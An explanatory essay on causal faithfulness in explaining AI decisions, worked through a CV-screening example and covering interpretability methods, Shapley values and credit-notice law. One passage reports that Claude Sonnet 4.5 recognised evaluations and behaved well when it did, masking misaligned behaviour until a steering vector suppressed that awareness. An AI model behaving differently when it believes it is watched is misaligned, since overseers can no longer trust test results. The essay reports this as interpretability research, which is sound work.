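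Its first part covers methods that approximate counterfactuals. For each text, such a method obtains a version in which one concept is different, either by having a language model rewrite the text or by finding another text that matches it in other relevant respects. The method then averages the differences between the outputs of the model being explained. Gat and colleagues allow errors in the approximate versions, as long as the errors average to zero. Averaging then removes the errors and leaves the average output under one intervention minus the average output under the other, which is the causal concept effect. The expected scores therefore equal the effects, so they are in the same order.

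The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about errors. Suppose that two changes have true effects of 0.10 and 0.05, and that a language model asked to make the second change also tends to polish the prose, which adds 0.08. The scores are then 0.10 and 0.13, which puts the changes in the wrong order. Generating more versions of each text reduces random error but not this kind of bias. In a case that shows how errors can arise, Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to weaken the cough in a patient's description of symptoms and told it that a cough could affect a sore throat. GPT-4 sometimes changed the sore throat too, and the researchers acknowledge that language models may not do this with the right frequency.

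The theorem's second part covers what Gat and colleagues call non-causal methods, meaning any calculation that uses only the texts, the model's outputs and the value of the concept in each text. They prove that for every process that could have generated the data, there is a slightly modified process and a new model for which such a method puts some pair of changes in the wrong order.

To see how the proof works, take a model that gives each CV a score. Management experience adds 3 points and the degree adds 1, and a non-causal method correctly ranks experience first. Now suppose that management experience comes only from the firm's trainee scheme, which gives it to everyone who attends. The software tells the model who attended, but the investigator's records leave this out. Let *N* be 1 if the CV shows no experience and 0 if it does, and let *H* be 1 if the applicant did not attend the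 scheme and 0 if she did. The new model is

*f′* = *f* + 4*N* − 4*H*

For every real applicant, *N* and *H* are equal, so the extra terms cancel and the new model gives the same scores as the old one. They stop cancelling when an investigator edits a CV, because the edit changes *N* but cannot change whether the applicant attended the scheme. Suppose an applicant has no experience and a score of 5. Writing experience into her CV adds the usual 3 points and removes the 4 points for *N*, but the deduction for *H* remains, so her score falls to 4. The effect of experience is now −1 and the degree still adds 1, so the correct order has reversed. The non-causal method has the same data as before, so it still ranks experience first, which is now wrong.

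The general proof does this with any two concepts. If their effects differ by *d*, extra terms of size 2*d* are enough to reverse the order. The printed proof gives the two extra terms the wrong signs, which would raise the first concept's effect instead of lowering it. The formula above fixes the proof by swapping the signs.

This is the two-screeners argument with a hidden variable in place of the degree. It is more general, because it shows that no analysis of the same records can help, however clever. But it shows only that for each process there is a nearby one where a non-causal method fails, not that the method fails on any particular model. Gat and colleagues also give the new model direct access to the hidden variable. A model given just the CV could respond to the trainee scheme only through some trace in the text, which an investigator with the same text could at least look for.

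The theorem also treats the two kinds of method unequally, because it makes an assumption that ensures counterfactual methods give the right answer but makes none to help the others. An investigator using one of the other methods could assume that no hidden variable influences both the experience and the score. That assumption is false in the example, so the example doesn't count against methods that rely on it. The assumption may be false in practice too, but so may the theorem's assumption about errors.

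One of the methods that Gat and colleagues recommend would fail in the example too. Their matching method compares a CV with an existing CV that differs in the chosen concept and agrees on the confounders that the investigator knows about. Every existing CV with management experience belongs to someone who attended the scheme, so matching gives the same difference of 3 points as before instead of the true effect of −1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the errors no longer average to zero and the matches therefore don't qualify as approximate counterfactuals. Running the model on an edited CV, with the record of the scheme left alone, would give the right answer. An investigator needs either that experiment or a true assumption that can stand in for it.

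### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research on the insides of language models. Their rule is that evidence from one rung of Pearl's ladder can't support a claim on the next, and they illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests. If certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses, a researcher may say that refusal can be predicted from them, but not that they compute it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism, because others might have the same effect.

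The rule comes from the theory of causal inference. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) named the Pearl Causal Hierarchy. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem states mathematically that an investigator needs knowledge from a given level of the hierarchy, or above, to infer something at that level. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright puts the rule more briefly as "no causes in, no causes out". The causal knowledge can come from an assumption instead of an experiment. For example, the assumption that there are no hidden confounders is a causal claim, so an investigator who adds it to observational data is supplying causal information.

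Ignoring the rule that a faithful explanation must be causal leads to practical problems. Joshi and colleagues cite cases involving probes, which are small classifiers that detect a concept in a network's activations. The probes were highly accurate, but pushing the activations in the direction a probe found did not reliably change the model's behaviour. They also cite edits to a model's stored facts that stopped working when somebody paraphrased the question.

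Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers to find out how often researchers claim more than their methods can show. They rated each claim's method and wording separately on a scale that rises from association to intervention to counterfactual. For wording, "correlates with" counted as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) had wording that readers could take as stronger than the method supports. The wording was one level too high in 76 of these and two levels too high in 23. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the pattern.

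The figure is rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the first set of judgments under human supervision, and Joshi and colleagues had 43 claims checked against the original papers. Seven language models then classified all the claims again using the same instructions. Their judgments of the wording agreed only moderately, below the threshold the researchers had set in advance, and the share of claims marked as too strong ranged from 34% to 66% across the models. Claude Opus 4.5 marked only 42% on this second pass.

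The instructions were also strict. A claim that a model "may encode" something counted the same as a claim that it does, and "the circuit" counted as a claim that no other circuit would work, even if the researchers only meant the one they had found. When Joshi and colleagues excluded the 12 claims that failed only because of conventional wording like this, the figure fell to 47%. They say the study measures how readers might misunderstand a paper, and that nobody should use it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

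Most of the one-level gaps came from experiments that researchers described in counterfactual language. The step from an experiment to a counterfactual claim is smaller for a neural network than for a headache, because a researcher can rerun the same input with one activation changed and everything else, including any random draws, held fixed. The rerun can show what the network would have done in that case, but not that a circuit is the only one that matters. The treatment of "encodes" is harder to defend. The word is at the counterfactual level in the study's instructions, but "X encodes Y" is an example of a claim about association in the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers. A researcher who used a probe and wrote "encodes" therefore made no overclaim by the checklist's standard, yet the same sentence was counted in the study as two levels too strong.

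## Can an explanation be faithful without being causal?

Some researchers who study the insides of neural networks don't accept the critics' standard and would rather judge an explanation by what they can do with it.

### Judging research by its results

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, explains why the team changed course. The team was disappointed with its own progress and that of others, and now recommends working on proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective test that researchers can run on today's models and that tracks progress towards a larger goal. A method that does well on the test counts as progress, even if nobody fully understands why it works.

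Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to build a steering vector, which is a list of numbers that they add to or subtract from a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. Subtracting the vector partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers were able to repair the test with a very incomplete picture of the model's internals.

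Nanda and colleagues also describe a mistake they made. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few features that people can sometimes name. They scored these tools by how accurately the features reconstructed the original activations. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given amount of error meant for understanding the network. The team learned more by testing whether classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, as predicted. They mostly did not. This is a good argument against spending years improving scores on a measure of explanation quality without checking whether better scores make the explanations more useful.

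Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state and test causal claims, but they describe causal methods as complementary to this approach. They want to know when success on a proxy task should carry over to new conditions. They cite research in which disabling part of a network suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit proved brittle when the inputs changed.

In the steering result, subtracting the vector may stop the model from recognising tests, or it may disrupt the model in some general way that makes it behave worse. Both explanations predict more misaligned behaviour on the tests. In conversations that the model already takes to be real, the first predicts no change and the second predicts worse behaviour. If the second is right, the 8% figure is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Nanda and colleagues call it a core difficulty to verify that such a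 change isn't just a side effect of the intervention.

An explanation that correctly predicts a model's decisions in one setting can also do so in a new one, even if nobody has ruled out rival explanations. This can happen by luck or because the rivals make the same predictions there. But a researcher has reason to expect it only after ruling out the rivals that make different predictions, which requires a causal experiment or a causal assumption.

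Pragmatists do many such experiments. Subtracting a steering vector is an intervention, and one of the proxy tasks that Google DeepMind recommends is predicting what an intervention will do. For example, if a single direction in the activations mediates a model's refusals, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. The real disagreement is about methods that work but explain nothing, which pragmatists are happy to use. Such methods are a sensible choice for someone who needs a better test, but they don't help a rejected job applicant who asked for an explanation.

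### Explanations that cite no causes

Some philosophers think the critics are wrong about explanation itself, because not every explanation is causal. In *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (2013), Marc Lange describes a mother who tries to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by 3. It makes no difference how she dealt the strawberries out or where they came from. Lange argues that such explanations work by showing that the outcome was more inevitable than any causal law could make it.

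Machine learning has cases like this too. Suppose a firm wants a logistic regression to shortlist people who have management experience or a business degree but not both (it may think that people with both soon leave). The model shortlists an applicant when *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ is above zero. To accept each kind of applicant with only one qualification, it needs

*b*₀ + *b*₁ > 0 and *b*₀ + *b*₂ > 0, so 2*b*₀ + *b*₁ + *b*₂ > 0

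To reject applicants with neither and applicants with both, it needs

*b*₀ ≤ 0 and *b*₀ + *b*₁ + *b*₂ ≤ 0, so 2*b*₀ + *b*₁ + *b*₂ ≤ 0

No coefficients can satisfy both lines, so the model will get at least one of the four kinds of applicant wrong, whatever data the firm trains it on. An engineer would not find the cause of these errors by examining the training run.

The proof doesn't show which kind of applicant the model gets wrong, though. One version might reject people who have only the degree, while another might accept people who have both. An applicant who wants to know why this model rejected her needs its actual coefficients. The result also depends on the firm's choice of a model that adds up separate contributions. With a third input, equal to 1 only for people with both qualifications, the model could classify all four kinds of applicant correctly.

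Mathematics can sometimes explain a single decision. If a scorecard awards at most 9 points and the pass mark is 10, everyone fails, and that fact completely explains why any particular person failed. The explanation is also faithful, since the scorecard does compare the total with the pass mark. This is probably the best case for Lange's side. But the explanation relies on two facts about the scorecard as well as on arithmetic, and lowering the pass mark could change the outcome, so Woodward would readily accept it as causal.

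Carl Craver and Mark Povich raised another difficulty in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations* (2017). If the mother had shared her strawberries equally among three children, it would follow with the same mathematical certainty that she didn't have 23, but her success wouldn't explain why. Something other than the mathematics has to determine which fact explains the other, and the causal order of events is an obvious candidate.

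Other philosophers defend non-causal explanation with examples from biology and physics. In a pattern called normalisation, a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours. Neuroscientists find it in different species and in brain regions where the underlying biology differs. Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Minimal Models and Canonical Neural Computations* (2014), argues that normalisation's efficiency at coding information explains why it is so widespread, and that the biological details of any one case would not explain this. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice make a similar point about fluids in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). Fluids made of very different molecules flow in much the same way, and so does an extremely crude computer model of a fluid. On their account, we explain this similarity by showing that most of the molecular details don't matter.

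These are good explanations of why a whole kind of system behaves as it does. Similarly, image classifiers trained separately tend to learn edge detectors in their early layers, and the statistics of natural images explain this better than a record of everything that happened inside one network would. But those statistics don't explain why one classifier labelled one photograph a dog, or even whether its edge detectors affected the label. Faithfulness is about particular decisions like this one, so these philosophers' examples give little reason to drop the causal requirement.

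### Models that explain themselves

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using interpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that if a simple explanation matched a complicated model on every input, it could replace the model. If it matches on only 90% of inputs, it is wrong about the model's decision for one person in ten. She also argues that simple models are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised fields. One of her examples is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use.

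Suppose the firm takes her advice and replaces its language model with a logistic regression:

log-odds(shortlist) = −1.39 + 2.77E + 0B

This formula gives a probability of 0.8 to applicants with management experience and 0.2 to everyone else, as the language model did. Changing the experience field from 0 to 1 adds 2.77 to the log-odds for every applicant, because that is how the program computes them. Rudin's proposal therefore meets the causal requirement easily, since anyone who can read the formula can tell, without running an experiment, what every change to the inputs would do.

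The same coefficients would be much less trustworthy in a surrogate, which can give weight to an input that the real model ignores. This error can't occur when the regression itself makes the decisions, because its coefficients are the weights it uses. If the fitting software happens to give half of the weight to each input, the model gives an applicant with only the degree a probability of 0.5.

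The coefficients still don't establish anything causal about the world. The 2.77, for example, doesn't show that managing people makes anyone better at the job, because both may result from something else, such as age. In practice, somebody also has to turn each CV into fields before the formula can use it, and if the firm gives that task to a language model, part of the decision is once again hard to explain.

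People may also misread a formula that describes the model perfectly. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two borrowers, Alice and Bob, whose risks of default are 0.10 and 0.25. A lender tells both that some input has a coefficient of 1.61, and both consider raising that input by one unit. This would multiply each borrower's odds of default by *e* to the power 1.61, or about 5. Alice's odds would go from 0.111 to 0.556, raising her risk to 0.357. Bob's risk would rise to 0.625, above the lender's threshold of 0.5 for high risk. Neither could tell from the coefficient that only Bob would cross the threshold.

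Dervovic and colleagues then tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JP Morgan. They showed participants the coefficients of small models with two inputs and an example of each model's output, then asked how the output would change if one input changed. Most people could tell whether the output of a logistic regression would go up or down. When they had to choose the approximate size of the change from four options, "don't know" was the most common response, wrong answers came second, and only a few answers were right.

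The participants did not know that they were looking at logistic regressions, which probably made the task harder than it would be for an engineer reading a documented model. But they weren't told the model type for the straight-line approximations either, and they still answered most of those questions correctly. The approximation turns a coefficient of 1.61 into a flat increase of 0.31 in risk, which would take Alice to 0.41 and Bob to 0.56. This is easy to use, but the logistic regression actually puts Alice at 0.357. A lender that kept the logistic regression and published the straight-line figures would give up some faithfulness to make the explanation easier to understand. A lender could avoid this by making its decisions with the straight-line model, but that model treats any risk below about 7% as zero and any risk above about 93% as certain.

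### Two ways to share out the credit

The two ways of calculating Shapley values, one true to the data and the other true to the model, give different answers for the original thousand CVs.

The screening model gives an applicant with both management experience (E) and the degree (B) a probability of 0.8. Its average over all applicants is 0.5, so the Shapley calculation divides the difference of 0.3 between E and B. It starts with neither input known, reveals them one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in the model's expected output. It then averages each input's credit over the two possible orders.

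The two versions differ only when the degree is known and the experience is not. The conditional version, which is true to the data, averages the model's output over the 500 applicants who have the degree. Of these, 400 also have experience, so the expected output is 0.68. The interventional version, which is true to the model, adds the degree to every CV and changes nothing else. The model doesn't use the degree, so the expected output stays at 0.5.

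| What is known about the CV | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| E and B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Credit to E** | **0.21** | **0.30** |
| **Credit to B** | **0.09** | **0** |

In the conditional version, the degree earns 0.18 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, which averages to 0.09. Experience earns 0.30 or 0.12, which averages to 0.21. In the interventional version, the degree earns nothing in either order and experience earns the full 0.30. (This isn't how far the applicant's probability would fall if she deleted her experience. It would fall by 0.6, but the Shapley calculation compares her with the average applicant, and half of all applicants have experience.)

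One advantage of the conditional version is that it uses only combinations of features that occur. The interventional calculation can involve CVs that nobody would send, such as one that describes ten years of management by a 17-year-old. A model's output for such a CV may be erratic, and averaging it in can distort the credit for realistic ones. The conditional version can also interest an auditor. If B were an applicant's sex instead of a degree, a credit of 0.09 would be a sign that the model's decisions favour one sex even though it never sees that field. Comparing the shortlisting rates, 68% and 32%, would show this more plainly.

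Only the interventional version shows which inputs the model used. Suppose the 200 people with just one of the qualifications had never applied. The conditional version would then give 0.15 each to experience and the degree, and it would do the same for a screener that reads only the degree. The interventional version would still give all the credit to whichever input the screener reads. The conditional figures accurately summarize how inputs and outputs are associated among these applicants, but they are not faithful to the model.

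### What the law asks for

European and American law both give some people a right to know why an automated system rejected them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her too great a risk. When she asked the credit agency for an explanation, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent information that, according to the Austrian court handling the case, showed that she had very good credit.

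The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as online recruitment without human involvement, an example given in the preamble. The Court held that the agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she could understand the decision and challenge it. A merely plausible explanation does not meet that requirement. If the agency had used a different procedure from the one it described, it had to explain the difference.

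The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't understand them. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, but it didn't require one. Such a statement explains how the model would respond to different data, not what would happen if the person had lived differently. An agency can't refuse to explain a decision simply by citing trade secrets. It has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

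In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender must give the actual reasons even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness, and the commentary's example is "age of automobile". But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short.

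The commentary also allows more than one way of choosing the main reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants. Suppose she scored 10 points for her car and 10 for her length of residence, while people who only just passed averaged 18 and 14, and all applicants averaged 20 and 24. Her car is the main reason under the first comparison, and her length of residence is under the second. Both answers are acceptable, and a lender that gave several reasons would probably list both factors. But a lender may not cite a factor it never scored, so conditional Shapley values, which can give weight to such a factor, are a risky way to write these notices.

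Recent changes have left the basic duty in place. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders they must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. The bureau withdrew this circular on May 12, 2025, along with another on the sample forms for notices, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. This removed the bureau's advice about the rule but did not change the rule. The bureau then amended the regulation's treatment of unintentional discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, according to its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on July 21, 2026. The commentary still requires lenders to give the actual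 reasons.

Both sets of rules require an explanation to give the factors that the system actually used, though neither uses the word "causal". A correlation in past decisions can't by itself establish which factors those were. The rules differ in how much else the person learns. If the screening model were deciding on loans, an American lender could send a rejected applicant only the words "management experience", while a European lender could tell her that with management experience, her chance of approval would have been 80% instead of 20%.

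## How can a regression on past decisions support a causal claim?

An investigator who wants to know whether a screening model uses the business degree can delete the degree from some CVs and run the model again. If they can't do that, or can't afford to, they can run a regression on past decisions instead.

Some of them have only logs. A company that builds a chat app on another firm's model can read its users' conversations but can't change how the model behaves. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs to estimate how a model's refusal affects the user's next move. An experiment would have meant getting models to answer risky requests that they normally refuse, and nobody can experiment on a version that the provider has withdrawn. Kireyev compared refused and answered conversations that opened with similar prompts. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data, a refusal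 made users about 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. (The model's decision is the cause in this study, whereas an explanation of a decision treats it as the effect.)

Others want to explain decisions that people and models make together. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) point out in *Can AI Judge You?* that a screening system can influence which applications get attention even when recruiters have the final say. An investigator can rerun the model on an edited CV, but can't repeat the recruiter's decision in the same way. Researchers can run experiments on people. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 1,725 professionals with hiring experience made 22,195 choices between invented candidates. These choices are good evidence of what recruiters value in a survey, but they don't show how one firm's recruiters treated its real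 applicants with a model's advice in front of them.

Sometimes the supposed cause is too expensive to vary. The ideal test of whether something in the training data made the model favour managers is to train the model again without it. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, note that developers can afford to train the largest models only once. For this reason, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) makes no causal claim about training data. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did edit training documents and retrain saved versions of a model on them, but many researchers have to compare models that already exist.

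A few causes can't be changed by editing a text at all. Developers use language models to grade other models' answers, and they worry that a model favours its own. Nobody can edit an answer so that a different model wrote it. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore fitted a regression to the grades that nine models gave to 5,364 answers, all written by the same nine models. A model that writes good answers deserves high grades, even from itself, so the researchers also had people grade every answer. In simplified form, their regression is

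judge's grade = *a* + *b* × human grade + *c* × (1 if the judge wrote the answer, 0 if not)

Here *c* is the extra credit that a judge gives its own answers over equally good answers by others. If *a* = 0, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.25, and two answers both have a human grade of 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to the other. In the real data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down.

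### Adding the missing variable

The human grade plays the same role in that regression as management experience does in ours. Suppose an investigator has the log of the original thousand CVs but can't query the model. The model shortlisted 340 of the 500 applicants with the degree and 160 of the 500 without it, so the odds of being shortlisted are 340/160 = 2.125 with the degree and 160/340 = 0.471 without. The odds ratio is about 4.5. Its logarithm, 1.51, is the degree's coefficient in a logistic regression with no other inputs. Adding management experience as a second input changes that coefficient greatly.

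| Inputs to the regression | Intercept | Coefficient of E (experience) | Coefficient of B (degree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −0.75 | – | 1.51 |
| B and E | −1.39 | 2.77 | 0 |

When the regression includes both experience and the degree, it compares applicants with the same experience. Among them, the share shortlisted is the same with and without the degree, so the degree doesn't help predict who is shortlisted.

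A significance test would not have revealed the problem. The 95% confidence interval around 1.51 runs from 1.24 to 1.77, and a million CVs in the same proportions would only narrow it around the same misleading number. The corrected estimate is exactly 0, but only because we made the proportions exact. It is less precise, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.39, because few applicants have one qualification without the other. The investigator could rule out an odds ratio of 4.5 for the degree but not one of 1.4.

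### The adjustment formula

The adjustment formula expresses the result of an intervention in terms of observable quantities. It provides the link between adding a variable to a regression and interpreting a coefficient causally, because adding the variable doesn't by itself give the coefficient a causal meaning.

We want P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b*)), the share of applicants the model would shortlist if somebody added the degree to every CV (*b* = 1) or deleted it from every CV (*b* = 0). We can split the applicants by experience, *e*, and average over the two groups:

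P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b*)) = Σₑ P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b*), *e*) × P(*e* | do(*B* = *b*))

So far this is only arithmetic. But editing the degree line doesn't change what the CV says about experience, so P(*e* | do(*B* = *b*)) is just P(*e*), the share of applicants with that experience. (This would be wrong if the question were about going to business school, which might lead to a management job.) Suppose also that applicants with the same experience don't differ in any other way that affects the decision and goes with the degree. Then, within each group, the applicants who already have the degree show what would happen if everyone had it, so P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b*), *e*) equals P(*Y* | *b*, *e*). Putting these two facts into the equation gives the adjustment formula:

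P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b*)) = Σₑ P(*Y* | *b*, *e*) × P(*e*)

The right-hand side contains no "do", so the log is enough to calculate it. The ordinary share shortlisted, P(*Y* | *b*), is the same sum with P(*e* | *b*) in place of P(*e*). It weights each experience group by its share of the applicants with the degree, or of those without it, instead of its share of all applicants.

| Question | Weight on experienced (80% shortlisted) | Weight on others (20% shortlisted) | Result |
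|---|---|---|---|
| Share among those with the degree | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Share among those without it | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Share if everyone had the degree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Share if nobody had the degree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The degree's causal concept effect is therefore 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. The same calculation for experience gives 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

### What has to be true

The investigator can read these numbers causally only if six assumptions hold.

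The most important assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding. In a causal graph, a back-door path is a route between the supposed cause and the decision that begins with an arrow into the cause, such as *X* ← *Z* → *Y*. The back-door condition requires that the variables in the regression block every such path and that none of them is an effect of the cause. In our CV example, nothing else that affects the model's decision can be correlated with the degree among applicants with equal experience. The assumption is false if business graduates also write more polished CVs and the model scores polished CVs higher.

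Confounders are easier to record for a model than for a doctor, who may act on something that nobody wrote down. A model's decision depends only on its input and its random draw, so a log of the whole input contains every confounder in some form. But no two CVs match in everything except the degree, so the investigator has to reduce each CV to a few labels and hope that they capture the confounders. Kireyev reduced each prompt to 1,024 numbers that summarise its content, plus a score for how risky the prompt was.

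König and colleagues stress that observational data can't show whether this assumption holds. Kireyev instead calculated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn each result. Kireyev also had a good argument that confounding was limited, since the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it, so chance partly decides which users meet a refusal. That argument doesn't carry over to explaining a model's decisions, because the random draw in our screening model affects the verdict but not which applicants list a degree.

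When the assumption is doubtful, researchers can still report the adjusted figures without calling them causal. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) studies logs from software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to make a language model more accurate. Gong and Wen adjusted for the earlier prompt's length and other factors. But the software tends to add instructions about how to approach a task after a prompt has failed, so these instructions may look harmful only because they appear in prompts that were already doing badly. Gong and Wen list several such influences that they couldn't measure, and describe their results as associations.

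Overlap is easier to check. At each level of experience, some applicants must have the degree and some must not. In our log, 400 experienced applicants have the degree and 100 don't, while 100 of the rest have it and 400 don't. Kireyev left one model out of the main results because it had refused 68% of the risky prompts, leaving too few answered ones for comparison. Adding labels to meet the assumption about confounding can violate overlap, because each label divides the applicants into smaller groups, some of which may contain only people with the degree.

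The change being studied must also be well defined. "Lists a degree from a top business school" covers both a famous name in the first line and an abbreviation on page two. If the model treats them differently, the coefficient is an average over whatever mixture is in the log. This problem affects experiments as much as logs. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and a model changed its answer 14.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. Most of the apparent sensitivity to gender may have been sensitivity to any edit.

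The formula also assumes that one applicant's CV doesn't affect the decision on another. That is reasonable when a model reads CVs one at a time, but not when it compares them. Roy and colleagues found that the order in which a model is given two CVs can change which one it picks.

Accurate measurement matters because controlling for a wrong label doesn't control for what the label is meant to measure. In the study of self-grading, the human grades stand in for the quality of each answer. Spiliopoulou and colleagues report that all three human graders agreed 81% of the time, but averaged only 0.28 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers rightly note that such measures can be misleading when most grades are the same. Still, if judges reward real qualities that the human grades missed, and these are more common in the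 judges' own answers, some of the apparent favouritism is deserved.

Finally, the regression needs an adequate functional form. Logistic regression with one coefficient per input assumes that experience adds the same amount to the log-odds whether or not the applicant has the degree. That assumption holds for our screening model. With only two yes-or-no inputs, an investigator could avoid it by calculating the four shares directly. Ten such inputs make 1,024 combinations, more than there are CVs in the log, so the investigator has to assume a pattern to fill the gaps. Kireyev guarded against a bad choice of form by estimating each effect in four ways that depend on different modelling assumptions. All four assume that there is no hidden confounding, and Kireyev acknowledges that their agreement is no evidence for this assumption.

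### Switching one label

An applicant who asks about her own rejection wants an estimate for her own CV, and the S-Learner provides one. It is a general method for estimating causal effects, and Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, adapted it to explain models that read restaurant reviews and predict a rating from one to five stars. Each review has labels for four concepts (food, service, ambience and noise), and each label is positive, negative or unknown. The procedure is as follows:

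1. Run the model on many reviews and record the probabilities it gives.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts those probabilities from the four labels.
3. Take one review, switch one of its labels, and see how far the regression's prediction moves.

For example, a review might praise the food and complain about the waiter. To estimate how much the complaint lowered the rating, the investigator switches the service label from negative to positive and keeps the other labels the same. This doesn't require rewriting the review or rerunning the model. If a dataset has no labels, other models can predict them from the text.

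On our CVs, the regression with both inputs predicts log-odds of −1.39, or a 0.2 probability of being shortlisted, for an applicant who has only the degree. Switching her experience label from 0 to 1 raises the log-odds by 2.77 and the probability to 0.8, so the estimated effect of experience is 0.6. Switching her degree label from 1 to 0 changes nothing, so the estimated effect of the degree is 0, whereas the plain comparison of shortlisting rates put it at 0.36.

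If the investigator switches a label for every applicant and averages the results, the S-Learner becomes the adjustment formula. The regression supplies P(*Y* | *b*, *e*), and averaging over the applicants supplies P(*e*). The S-Learner therefore needs the same six assumptions as the formula. It also gives two CVs with the same labels the same estimate, even if their text differs, so its estimates are less specific to each applicant than they appear.

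### Choosing the inputs at random

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, also fits a simple regression to a model's outputs, but it generates the inputs itself. To explain a decision about a text, it makes many copies with random words removed and runs the model on each one. It then fits a linear regression with one variable per word, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. If LIME treated the experience and the degree on a CV as two units to keep or delete, it would find a coefficient of 0.6 for experience and 0 for the degree.

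The regression works as before, but we trust it for a different reason. In the log, having a degree was correlated with experience because of how careers develop. But LIME randomly selects which features to keep in each copy, so nothing about the applicant can influence the selection.

A regression on past decisions can support a causal claim when the inputs follow a factorial design, which includes every combination of them. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) described invented applicants by gender, race, age, citizenship and education, with two options for each, which makes 32 profiles. Eighteen models rated each profile ten times in each of three settings, for a total of 17,280 ratings. Having a degree raised the average rating by 1.54 points out of 100 for credit, 2.13 for hiring and 1.22 for renting a flat. Because every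 combination appears equally often, each regression coefficient equals the difference between two average ratings.

Suppose that, instead of using our log, an investigator writes 1,000 CVs, 250 for each combination of experience and degree. The model shortlists 200 in each experienced group and 50 in each of the others. That is 250 of the 500 CVs with a degree and 250 of the 500 without, so the degree's coefficient is now 0 even in a regression that leaves experience out. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) uses this kind of design, called factorial, for its freelancer profiles because freelancers' qualifications tend to go together in real life.

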